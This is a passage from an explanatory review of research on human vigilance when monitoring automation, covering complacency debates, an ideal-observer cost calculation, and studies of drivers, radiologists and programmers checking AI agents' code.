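
Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, missing one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of people correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Most were evidently paying enough attention to catch an error that appeared on the screen as a report, so people having stopped watching can't fully explain why so few caught the miss.

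Eye tracking showed that people who detected the errors looked at the centre feed longer and more often. People's trust fell when they detected an error but rose when they missed one, as we would expect if people learn only from the failures they notice.

But this experiment had no manual condition either. The missed target may have been hard to see, and people searching the feeds without help might also have found it only a third of the time.

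In a single-failure experiment at the University of Western Australia, 192 people worked in an air traffic simulation with automation that highlighted possible conflicts between aircraft, automation that resolved the conflicts itself, or both. Among people who had only the highlighting, the share who missed its failure was 42 percentage points higher than among people whose automation resolved conflicts and failed to resolve one. The researchers suggested that people had come to rely on the highlighting to show them where to look. Everyone in this experiment also had some form of automation, so it shows which kinds of failure people miss more often, but not how they would have done by hand.

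### Explanations of the vigilance decrement

Researchers disagree about why detection falls during a long watch, and the disagreement matters here because the explanations make different predictions about manual work.

Some researchers think that monitoring is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies by Warm and others in which people found monitoring stressful and mentally demanding. If this is right, people who do a task by hand should also get worse over time, perhaps faster, because they have more to do. Automation that lightens the load should then slow the decline, and any disadvantage of monitoring should shrink as the session goes on.

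Tiredness seems to affect how people handle automation failures. In Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 204 students supervised simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods and rated their fatigue every three minutes. The automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts and left six for the student. Students dealt with fewer of those six when they had recently felt more tired than usual, and students who were more tired than the others also dealt with fewer. But an earlier experiment by the same group found that people who were not very tired responded faster as their fatigue increased. Neither result shows whether fatigue harms monitoring more than it harms manual work. In the 2025 experiment, the students worked by hand only during practice.

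Other researchers blame too little stimulation. On this view, people become less alert because almost nothing happens and they have almost nothing to do. Regular manual work should keep them alert, so detection should decline much less when they do the task by hand than when they monitor automation, and the gap should grow with time.

Molloy and Parasuraman's results don't clearly favour either boredom or depletion as the explanation. Students with three tasks had plenty to do and still caught fewer late failures than early ones, which fits depletion better than boredom. Students with the simple visual task had little to do and also got worse. That looks like boredom, but depletion could also explain it if watching is tiring. The students who only watched the gauges should have been fairly bored, but they did as well late as early.

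A newer explanation is mind wandering, the psychologists' term for thoughts unrelated to the task, such as memories or plans for dinner. It can happen when a person is neither tired nor drowsy, and people may even do it on purpose to escape a dull job. Estimates of the share of time people spend mind wandering range from 24% to 60%, according to Gouraud and colleagues' review. If mind wandering causes the decline, the benefit of manual work depends on how often it brings the person's attention back to the task. A job that needs a decision every minute should leave less room for other thoughts than one in which a person may look at a screen for half an hour without deciding anything.

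### Mind wandering by hand and with an autopilot

To test whether automation makes people's minds wander more, researchers have to compare manual and automated sessions of the same length. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) did so in *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention*, with 17 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Each person guided a simulated drone past obstacles for 45 minutes on one day and supervised an autopilot doing it for 45 minutes on another. Matching the session lengths and varying which role came first removed some of the usual problems with this comparison.

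A group of obstacles appeared about every 45 seconds. In the manual session, the person chose whether to steer left or right and later clicked to return to the original path. In the automated session, the autopilot made both decisions and the person clicked to acknowledge each one, so people made about the same number of clicks in both sessions. About every two minutes, a second screen showed a question about where their attention had just been.

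People reported thoughts unrelated to the task about half the time. During the first 20 minutes, mind wandering did not differ between the automated and manual sessions. After that, it increased under automation but did not increase significantly in the manual session. Neither time nor automation alone can explain this, because the sessions were equally long and automation made no difference at first. The result fits the idea that manual decisions keep bringing people back to the task. It is hard to reconcile with a simple depletion account, because people rated the manual session as more demanding.

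These were self-reports, and someone who has just made a mistake may conclude that their mind must have been wandering. Gouraud and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by scheduling the questions independently of events in the task, and performance stayed high in both sessions. People's pupils were also slightly smaller in the ten seconds before they reported mind wandering than before they reported paying attention, so the reports seem to reflect a real difference in mental state.

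A more serious limitation is that people in the manual session only had to choose a direction, not search for faults. The computer detected each obstacle 13 seconds before impact and drew an orange circle around the drone. The autopilot made only one wrong choice in the automated session, and the researchers did not compare how well people detected faults in the two roles. The experiment shows that automation can add to mind wandering over time, but it does not show how many more failures people miss as a result.

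Other studies suggest that mind wandering could impair performance. Gouraud and colleagues cite driving-simulator research in which people whose minds were wandering reacted more slowly to unexpected events. In an experiment by Casner and Schooler, pilots flew simulated approaches lasting 16 minutes, and those whose minds had wandered sometimes forgot to make radio reports they had been told to make. But higher levels of automation did not significantly increase mind wandering overall. It was more common when everything seemed to be under control and the pilots had no tasks to do on the system.

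Gouraud and colleagues proposed two reasons why automation might have this effect. People might see that the autopilot never makes mistakes and decide they can think about something else. Or they might feel they are no longer in control and so lose interest in the task, however well the machine does it.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) tested whether people let their minds wander because they think the automation is safe. Its 16 participants monitored an autopilot that steered the wrong way past either 7% or 40% of the obstacle groups. If that explanation were right, people's minds should have wandered more with the better autopilot, but the experiment detected no such increase. With both autopilots combined, thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. People trusted the better autopilot more, but they were no more likely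 to report mind wandering when their trust was high.

A moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed with so few people. Still, people's minds wandered more as time passed, even though the autopilot made a dangerous mistake in two of every five cases, which gave them a strong reason to watch. This experiment had no manual session, so it can't show whether the increase came from supervising automation or from spending 50 minutes on a repetitive job. *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, however, reports that the rate of mind wandering stayed mostly stable during a later experiment with the same kind of drone task. One possible reason is that people knew how long the session would last and paid more attention as the end approached. An operator partway through an eight-hour shift doesn't have that reason to become more attentive.

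### A decline or a gap

A decline in detection during an automated session does not alone show a monitoring gap, because the same people might have declined just as much by hand. A gap also does not have to grow with time. People could check less from the start of an automated session than they would by hand, and then get worse at the same rate in both roles.

The two-hour radar experiment by Thackray and Touchstone allows a direct comparison because both groups worked for the same length of time. The aided students' lag behind the unaided students had almost disappeared by the late pair of aircraft, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. In that experiment, the long watch mainly harmed the people working without automation, as the depletion account predicts.

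In the drone experiment, by contrast, mind wandering increased over time only under automation. The two experiments measured different things, but the manual work was also very different. The unaided radar students had to find a pair of aircraft only about every five minutes, while the people guiding the drone had to make a decision every 45 seconds. Manual control may protect people from the effects of a long watch only if it gives them something to do. When the manual job is mostly watching, people can become tired and inattentive even without automation.

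In the gauge task, people have to watch the gauges even when they do the task by hand. If faults were as rare as they are under automation, people might get worse at manual checking over time, much as they do at monitoring.

Many other comparisons between the two roles are too short to show the effect of a long watch. In the Delft flight experiment by van den Eijkel and colleagues, each flight lasted 8 to 12 minutes, and six of the eight contained a fault. The pilots had no time to become bored and little reason to expect an uneventful flight. They noticed an engine failure equally quickly in both roles, but this is little evidence of how quickly a pilot would notice one after watching an autopilot for hours.

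A better test would have people do long sessions both by hand and with automation, with one fault per session, early for some people and late for others. Comparing early and late detection by hand would show the ordinary vigilance decrement, and comparing the two roles at each time would show what automation adds. Such a test needs many people, because each person either catches the fault or misses it. With separate groups, an experimenter would need about 50 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding a real drop in detection from 83% to 58%. Testing two roles at two times would take at least 200 people, and finding out whether the gap between the roles grows over time would take more.

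## Whether looking less often is a mistake

A person with several jobs to do has good reason to look rarely at one that rarely needs them. The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to research on complacency in *Attention and complacency* (2000), and Moray developed it in a 2003 paper. They argued that missing a failure of reliable automation does not show complacency, though they did not dispute that people miss such failures. To show complacency, an experimenter must establish that the person looked less often than an ideal observer would have in the same situation, and the well-known experiments had not established this.

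### The ideal observer

The idea of an ideal rate of looking came from research on how people read several instruments at once, such as *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report to NASA by Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966). John Senders borrowed a theorem from communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequencies above B cycles per second, about 2B evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. A person therefore needs to look about every five seconds at a dial that swings once every ten seconds, but only every 30 seconds at one that swings once a minute. Looking more often adds no information and leaves less time for the other dials.

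Moray called people "complacent" if they look less often than the ideal observer, "sceptical" if they look more often, and "eutactic" if they look about as often. Even eutactic people will miss some faults, because a person can look at only one place at a time and a fault may come and go while they are looking elsewhere.

A low detection rate is some evidence that a person looked infrequently, because nobody can see a shifted pointer without looking at it while it is shifted. But it can't show that the person should have looked more. SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an article in an online reference work on aviation safety, takes the argument too far when it claims that detection depends on how clear a signal is and how much evidence a person wants before responding, rather than on how often they look.

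Eye-movement recordings alone can't show whether looking less often is a mistake. The air traffic controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less with a computer aid than without it, but that comparison uses their manual work as the standard, and they may have looked more than they needed to when working by hand.

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*, an article about accident investigation.

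### When a look is worth its cost

A small calculation makes the argument exact. It is only an illustration and does not come from Moray's papers. Suppose that failures occur at an average rate of f per second and that each stays visible for W seconds. Catching one is worth v, and each look costs k, perhaps because the target drifts while the person's eyes are away from it. The person looks every T seconds, where T is at least W, and notices any failure that is visible at that moment. Each look then has a chance fW of finding a failure, so

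net gain per second = (fvW − k) / T.

If fvW is greater than k, the person should look once every W seconds. Looking more often would only find the same failures again. If fvW is less than k, the person should never look. Looking is worthwhile only if k/v, the effort of a look as a share of the value of a catch, is below fW.

In the gauge task, 16 shifts occur in ten minutes and each lasts 10 seconds, so looking is worthwhile under manual control if k/v is below about 0.27. When a machine handles 14 of the 16, the limit falls to about 0.033. If the 16 shifts were spread over 30 minutes, the limit would be about 0.089 by hand and about 0.011 with the machine handling the same share. At either frequency, a person whose k/v lies between the two limits should watch the gauges when working by hand and ignore them when the machine is working.

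That person would have a monitoring gap of 100 percentage points without any fault of attitude or attention. Real gaps are smaller, and one reason may be that people don't look at even intervals. Suppose instead that looks come at random moments, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance of catching a failure is then 1 − e^(−λW), and the net gain per second is fv(1 − e^(−λW)) − kλ. This is largest when fvWe^(−λW) = k, which gives a detection rate of

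d = 1 − k / (fvW),

or zero if k is greater than fvW.

Under this formula, failures get past the person at a rate of f(1 − d) = k/(vW), which does not depend on the machine's reliability. A person who looks at the best rate therefore lets through as many faults with a mediocre machine as with none, and the machine's only benefit is that the person looks less often. Fewer faults get through only when the machine is more reliable than the person's own manual detection rate, and by then the person has stopped looking.

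In the next table, k/v is 0.067, which makes the best manual detection rate 75%, and the reliability levels come from Singh's 1997 experiment. The person is assumed to always know which level the alternating machine is at.

| Condition in the gauge task | Best detection rate in the calculation | Approximate rate in the 1993 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 75% (set to match) | 75% |
| Constant reliability, 56% | 43% | a third, for constant reliability overall |
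| Constant reliability, 87.5% | 0% | a third, for constant reliability overall |
| Alternating reliability | 33% | 82% |

### Comparing the calculation with the experiments

The calculation explains why other work matters so much. When watching the gauges is a person's only job, they give up almost nothing by looking, so they should look all the time. People in that situation caught nearly every failure. In their 2019 experiment, Foroughi and colleagues also found that people caught fewer failures when their workload was high. This fits the calculation, since a busy person gives up more with each look, but overload alone would produce the same result.

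It also gives a reason why detection in the gauge task fell only after about 20 minutes. People can't know at the start how often the machine fails, so they should look less only as they find out.

By this calculation, the best policy for people with the highly reliable machine was to ignore the gauges. They still caught about a third of its failures, so they were looking more than they needed to, and Moray would have called them sceptical. But the calculation leaves out one benefit of looking. A person who never checks a machine can't tell when it has begun to fail, so an occasional look is worth something even when it finds no fault.

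People see only the failures they catch, so they can also act sensibly on a wrong estimate of how often the machine fails. Someone who catches a third of the failures of an 87.5% reliable machine would put the limit for k/v at about 0.011, when it is 0.033. If their k/v is 0.02, missing information, rather than their attitude, will lead them to stop looking when they should continue.

The calculation is least accurate for the alternating machine. People detected its failures far more often than the formula predicts, and even more often than they detected faults by hand. Uncertainty about the machine should make looking more valuable, but it is hard to see why looking would be more valuable than when the person has to find every fault alone.

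With k/v at 0.067, the version with evenly spaced looks implies that a person should watch a 56% reliable machine exactly as closely as they watch the gauges by hand, because the limit is still 0.117. But people do worse at monitoring than by hand even when reliability is low. The version with random looks allows for this difference, so the finding doesn't refute the general argument, but it shows how much the answer depends on details that nobody has measured.

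Neither version covers people who look at a fault and don't notice it. When Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking display, people could look at them without moving their eyes, but the gap remained. A defender of the ideal observer could reply that k should include the mental effort of judging where a pointer is centred. That may be right, but if k can stand for any reason a person might not notice a fault, the calculation can fit every result.

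### Attempts to measure looking against a standard

Researchers can test the argument properly only if they set a standard before seeing how people behave. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes such a standard for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can find the strategy with the lowest penalty and measure how far people fall short of it.

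In that model, the best strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. Despite the apparent contradiction, this can agree with Moray if looking takes little effort. In the calculation with evenly spaced looks, anyone whose k/v is below 0.033 should look every ten seconds both by hand and with the 87.5% reliable machine. A small change in the assumed effort of a look therefore determines whether a person who looks less often at a reliable machine is making a mistake.

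The model, applied to data from an earlier experiment, showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. The paper concludes that this improvement is inconsistent with blaming complacency for their poor monitoring, because complacency should have made it less efficient. They may have been slow to learn a good strategy because they saw so few failures. The conclusion depends on how the model weighs outcomes such as a missed failure, which the people in the experiment may have weighed differently.

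Manzey and colleagues used a different standard with their simulated life-support system. For most faults, a student had to open two to four particular readings to confirm or reject the computer's diagnosis, and the researchers counted how many of these each student opened. Their first experiment, with 56 engineering students, included a group who diagnosed every fault by hand from the same readings.

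Opening all the necessary readings protects people from accepting a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier studies with this kind of task in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, most of them without checking it fully. But the safest way to check is not necessarily the most efficient. The readings that confirm a diagnosis are much the same as those a person would use to make it, so someone who always checks everything still does much of the work the aid was supposed to save. If the aid is nearly always right and other jobs are waiting, an ideal observer might check only some of its diagnoses.

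Laboratory tasks with no automation in them could test how people decide whether a look is worthwhile. In *Putting Attentional Control to a Normative Test*, Fröber, Grätz and Mayr describe a task in which people earn money for each piece of work they complete and can give up some of it to check a cue about which of two tasks matters. The experimenter sets the price of a look, so researchers don't have to guess k afterwards. They note that psychologists still know little about what the best division of attention is, or how close people come to it.

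In a simulation of this kind of task by the Cognitive Dynamics Lab, the best amount of checking depended on how long a check took and how quickly a person did the main work, but the payoff often changed little across a wide range around that amount. The same is true of the calculation for the gauge task with random looks. Under manual control, the best average interval between looks is about seven seconds, but a person who looks every five or every 11 seconds on average still gets at least 90% of the greatest possible net gain. Looking every five seconds catches about 86% of the faults, and looking every 11 seconds catches about 60%. Two people can therefore differ by 26 percentage points in detection even though neither has made much of a mistake in terms of net gain.

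### The argument over the word

Other critics rejected complacency as a scientific idea. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion mistaken for an explanation. They objected that the term replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking the first into parts that researchers can measure. They also argued that no evidence could prove it false, and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant for. Dekker and David Woods had made similar criticisms in 2002.

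SKYbrary lists some of the labels that the literature has used in place of complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a low index of suspicion. Calling a controller self-satisfied explains no more than calling the controller complacent, because neither label explains how the state arises or how it makes someone miss an aircraft.

Railway accident reports also use the word "complacency", including in a case where nobody was monitoring automation. According to Aerossurance, British rail investigators reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. In one near miss, close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back along the line after lunch while trains were running. They had made the same walk earlier that day without trouble and assumed they could do it again. The team agreed that complacency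 was a factor, but the useful detail is the earlier walk, which would be just as useful without the word.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker, Woods and Hollnagel in 2008. They dealt mainly with the related ideas of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers could measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own reports, and that many experiments had linked them to performance while distinguishing them from it.

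The reply is convincing about workload, which researchers can raise or lower by changing the task and then measure in several independent ways. It is less convincing about complacency. Many experiments have shown that people miss automation failures, but Moray objected that misses alone don't show whether people looked too little, so counting misses in more experiments can't answer his objection.

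The charge that no evidence could disprove complacency is fair when a researcher infers complacency from the missed failures it is supposed to explain, but not when someone has set a standard in advance for how often to look. The sampling model provided such a standard, and a result then counted against complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel themselves wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to features of performance. How often a person looks at a gauge is a feature of performance, so defining complacency as looking less often than a stated standard gives both sides most of what they asked for, though who should set the standard remains in dispute.

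In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) widen their criticism to the whole field. They argue that it has treated people as unreliable parts of a machine and tried to remove the variation in how they work, and that this variation keeps badly designed systems running. One of their examples is a 1996 study of operating theatres by Richard Cook and David Woods. Anaesthetic teams found that a new computer display made rapid changes in blood pressure hard to follow, so before every operation they went through a long routine of relabelling and rearranging it into what they came to call the "normal" screen.

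The anaesthetists had made each look require less effort, as an ideal observer would want. This does not show that people always adjust their work so well. Someone who stops checking a machine after a run of successes is also adapting, and that person and their supervisor may not be able to tell whether the change is good until the machine fails.

### When the operator's costs differ from the designer's

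Looking less often may make sense for the operator but still leave the system unsafe. In a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, the safety engineer Gemma Innes-Jones describes operators as weighing the lower workload of monitoring less against the perceived risk of an automation failure. Someone else may judge both the benefit and the risk differently.

The person in the table has a k/v of 0.067, which is above the limit of 0.033 for the 87.5% reliable machine, so this person should not look at the gauges. If a caught failure is worth ten times as much to the company or the public, their k/v is only 0.0067, and they would want the person to look every ten seconds. Neither side is mistaken, because they value catching the same failure differently.

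Checking the automation can also affect the operator and the designer differently. Each check makes the operator late with a radio call or lets a target drift off centre, and a supervisor may notice these lapses every day. A designer who writes "the operator will monitor the system" into a specification experiences neither problem, and can easily assume that monitoring doesn't interfere with other tasks.

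The disagreement gets worse as machines improve. Bainbridge observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Failures become rarer, but those that remain may be ones only a person can handle. For a designer, the greater harm of each failure can offset its rarity, but an operator sees every day how rare failures are and may never see the harm they do.

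If a system fails once in 10 million hours and the failure stays visible for ten seconds, looking is worthwhile only if catching the failure is worth about 3.6 billion times the effort of a look. If a look takes one second of a person's time, a catch has to be worth about 114 years. Airline passengers might well consider looking worthwhile by that standard, since a crash could take thousands of years of life from them in total. But an operator who worked for 20,000 hours would have about one chance in 500 of ever meeting the failure, and would have to look every ten seconds throughout to be sure of catching it.

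Telling such an operator to be less complacent might change the value they put on a catch, but it changes none of the other quantities. The designer can change some of those, such as how long a missed shift stays on the screen. If it stayed for 100 seconds instead of ten in the gauge task, the limit for the 87.5% reliable machine would rise from 0.033 to 0.33. The person with a k/v of 0.067 would then have good reason to look, and one look every 100 seconds would be enough. This works only if the fault does no serious harm before the operator sees it.

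## Drivers, clinicians and people supervising AI agents

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated cockpits or radar screens. Drivers, doctors and programmers now supervise machines too, and researchers have often reported that they miss the machine's mistakes. But a missed mistake shows a monitoring gap only if people would have caught it when doing the work themselves. Several driving experiments can test this because they include a manual condition. Medical researchers can easily add one, since a doctor can read the same scan with or without a computer's help. Most studies of people who supervise AI agents have measured only how well they check the agent's work, and for some of that work a manual condition would make no sense.

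### Hazards on the road

In a 1999 simulator experiment by Dick de Waard and colleagues, the automation failed to react when another vehicle cut in front of the car, and half of the drivers did not take back control. This was a single event, and the figure alone doesn't show how many people would have reacted too late when driving by hand.

Later experiments compare manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and keeps its speed but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which people drove a simulator for 40 minutes and pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they noticed a hazard. Overall, hazard detection did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving, but it got worse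 more quickly under automation as the drive went on. Drivers gave more false alarms and became less able to tell hazards from harmless events.

*Mind the road* reports a weaker version of this pattern, from a simulator experiment that also recorded drivers' brain activity. Drivers responded to hazards about equally fast whether they were driving by hand or monitoring the automation. Over time, their responses slowed slightly with automation but stayed about the same when they drove by hand.

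Both driving results are the opposite of what happened in the two-hour radar experiment, perhaps because driving by hand requires constant small actions and searching a radar screen does not.

Research on sleepiness agrees with the driving results, but it is only context because it did not measure how many faults people caught. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, 59 people in three experiments drove a simulator for about 48 minutes and supervised a self-driving car for the same length of time. Supervising brought out sleepiness that driving had kept hidden. *Underload on the Road*, a review, notes that most research on partial automation uses monotonous highways with little traffic, where people have little to do whether they are driving or supervising, so the results may not apply to busy streets.

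Lee and colleagues did use a busy street, and they measured whether drivers braked or steered. Forty-eight people sat in a full-size car in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each made four drives of about nine minutes, two by hand and two with their hands off the wheel while automation steered and held the car at 30 miles per hour. Every drive had six events. In three, a pedestrian crossed from the left or the right, or an oncoming car turned across the road. In the other three, the pedestrian stopped just before the road or the car waited. The researchers told the drivers that the automation could not detect any hazards.

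Eye recordings showed that drivers looked at the real hazards about equally early in both roles. With automation, they looked about half a second earlier at one of the pedestrians who stopped, but they reacted later to every real hazard. In the table, zero is when the event became dangerous, so a negative number means drivers reacted beforehand.

| Hazard | First reaction by hand | First reaction with automation | Delay |
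|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 0.97 seconds |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 seconds | 0.66 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car | −1.64 seconds | −0.59 seconds | 1.05 seconds |

A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 13 metres in a second, so a delay of this size could easily determine whether it hits someone.

Since the drivers had looked at the hazards in time, the delay must have come between looking and acting. Part of it may be physical, because a hand or foot takes time to reach the controls. The drivers may also have waited for more evidence, as the watchers in Wickens and Kessel's steering experiment seemed to do. They were less ready to act on a mere possibility. In the fitted results for night driving, a typical driver driving by hand had about a 42% chance of reacting to the pedestrian who approached from the right and stopped,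 compared with about 5% with automation.

The experiment may exaggerate the difference. Drivers were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking switched it off, so they had a reason to hold off braking. Any steering movement of more than two degrees also counted as a reaction, and people who steer by hand sometimes make movements that large in normal driving.

These delays probably have a different cause from the gap in the gauge task. The automation never dealt with a hazard, so drivers didn't see the repeated successes that might have led them to stop watching. They also met an event about every minute, which left little time for boredom. A car that brakes for nearly every pedestrian might produce a larger gap, because its driver would learn to expect it to brake.

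Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to an unannounced failure if they had kept their hands on the wheel. The experiment compared two kinds of automation rather than automation with manual driving, but its result agrees with the Delft results for pilots who rested a hand on the control column.

### Scans that a doctor reads once

A radiologist who reads scans with a computer's help is in much the same position as a person in the gauge task. The computer marks what it finds, and the radiologist has to find whatever it misses. The equivalent of the manual condition is reading the same scan without the marks.

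Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues made this comparison in 2004 with breast X-rays. Twenty readers judged 60 cases, half of them with cancer, using software that marked suspicious areas. Another 19 judged the same cases without it. Readers who had the software found a smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. This is a monitoring gap in a real professional task, although the two groups of readers may not have been equally skilled.

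The loss in overall detection depended on how the researchers chose the cases. They deliberately included an unusually large share of cancers that the software had got wrong, about half. In a clinic, software that rarely fails could increase the total number of cancers found even if readers did worse on the few it missed.

It matters that both groups saw the same cases, because computers tend to fail on difficult images. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that looks for bleeding in head scans and does worse when the patient has moved, earlier surgery has changed the anatomy or the image is poor. Radiologists presumably find many of these scans harder too. Suppose that radiologists working alone find 85% of all bleeds but only 60% of the ones the AI misses, and that radiologists using the AI find 45% of the ones it misses. The difference on those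 missed bleeds is 15 percentage points, but comparing 45% with 85% would make it look like 40.

Reading a scan also differs from watching a process over time. A shifted pointer in the gauge task disappears after 10 seconds, but a tumour stays on the image until the reader moves on. A miss therefore usually means the reader stopped searching too early or saw the tumour and judged it harmless. Noticing it a few seconds late hardly matters, but a false alarm can send a healthy person for further tests. The reader has to decide about every scan, while a person watching an autopilot may have nothing to decide for half an hour. Long sessions can still tire readers, and in screening they may see a great many normal images before a cancer.

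An AI can also change when a radiologist reads a scan. The system that Gaube and colleagues describe moves suspicious scans up the queue. If it misses a bleed, that scan stays further down, and a radiologist may notice the bleed only after a delay that harms the patient. A study that shows readers one scan at a time and records their answers would not detect this harm.

Some medical automation needs watching over time. Automated insulin systems for diabetes measure blood sugar and adjust the dose, even while the person is asleep. Gaube and colleagues warn that these systems may make people less vigilant and mask bodily symptoms, much as an autopilot can hide a failing engine, but they don't measure how often this happens. To measure the gap between monitoring and manual dosing, researchers would have to compare how well people noticed wrong doses with and without the automation, but patients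 who dosed themselves would usually know more about their recent doses.

### Programmers who check an agent's code

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out the steps toward a given goal, such as editing files and running code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people check such an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills had an agent write six short functions. They could read the code, change it, test it with their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run a set of automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functions.

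The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained an obvious mistake that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, one that passed the checks. People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements as 4 or 5 out of 5.

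One task was to add up each customer's charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error. A person had to read the code closely or think of a better test, such as a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero.

The researchers used recordings of each session to find where people's checking failed.

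| What people did | Number of the 71 cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. People almost always checked something, but often they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. When they produced the right evidence, they usually understood it. In the formula for looking and noticing, most of the loss came from looking in the wrong place.

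Visible failures seemed to make people check better, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious mistake, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the idea that people learn from the failures they notice and relax after successes. Only six people had the tasks in the second order, however, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

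People also improved after they saw the results of their first three tasks, from fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The share of defects fixed also varied from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

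The experiment had no manual condition, because everyone had to use the agent. It shows that people miss an agent's mistakes, but not that they do worse than when they write the code themselves. Only one person in 12 fixed the most commonly missed defect, which was that the code treated two classes as overlapping when one ended at the moment the other began. If 11 in 12 programmers working by hand would also have made that mistake and left it in, using the agent made no difference to how often the defect remained.

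Researchers could use two manual conditions here. In one, people would write the function themselves, and the experimenter would count how many finished versions contained the defect to see whether using the agent leads to worse code. In the other, people would review a colleague's code containing the same defect, to see whether people check an agent's work less carefully than a person's. Neither is quite like manual control in the gauge task, where the same faults occur whoever is checking.

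People also do badly when they judge only a single rule. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result breaks a stated rule. Half the assertions were wrong because they would have rejected some correct results. The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions, but also judged 26% of the correct ones to be wrong. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment. Plain English explanations did not help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation did. This experiment had no manual condition either, so the programmers might have done just as badly with assertions written by people.

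In *More code, less validation*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write programs. The best predictor of how productive they felt with AI was how many lines of its code they usually accepted at once. This suggests that people may judge the tool by how much code they get rather than by whether they have checked it. The survey relied on what the scientists reported, so it could not measure how often they missed errors, with or without AI.

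*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from the same survey, each about one occasion when a scientist had used AI. Scientists mentioned running the code in 53% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. Their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to how they had checked. Earlier research had found that scientists rarely test their own code formally, and the study had no accounts of work done by hand for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the informal checking is due to AI.

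Two studies cited in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) come closer to a comparison with manual work. In one, 69 students, researchers and professional developers programmed both with and without AI. They typically completed more than twice as much of a task with AI, but the study measured how much they produced rather than how many faults they caught. In the other, undergraduates did worse at finding and correcting errors in AI-written code than at programming tasks designed by their teachers. Correcting code and writing it are different tasks, so this does not directly test whether people monitor a task worse than they perform it by hand.

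### Why an agent's work is hard to check

In the gauge task, anyone who looks at the right gauge can see a fault, but there may be no evidence of a mistake in an agent's work until somebody runs the right test or works through the logic. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, divides checking into running the code and reading it. Running works only if the code is complete enough to run. People can read any code, but they tend to skim AI-written code instead of thinking through what it does.

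Skimming is risky because the mistakes often look reasonable. In an example from Kaufman and Murali, a function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The AI's assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it ignores two identical numbers, which are as close as two numbers can be. A reader who sees that it compares every pair of different numbers could easily conclude that it is correct. By contrast, a shifted pointer in the gauge task looks at least somewhat unusual.

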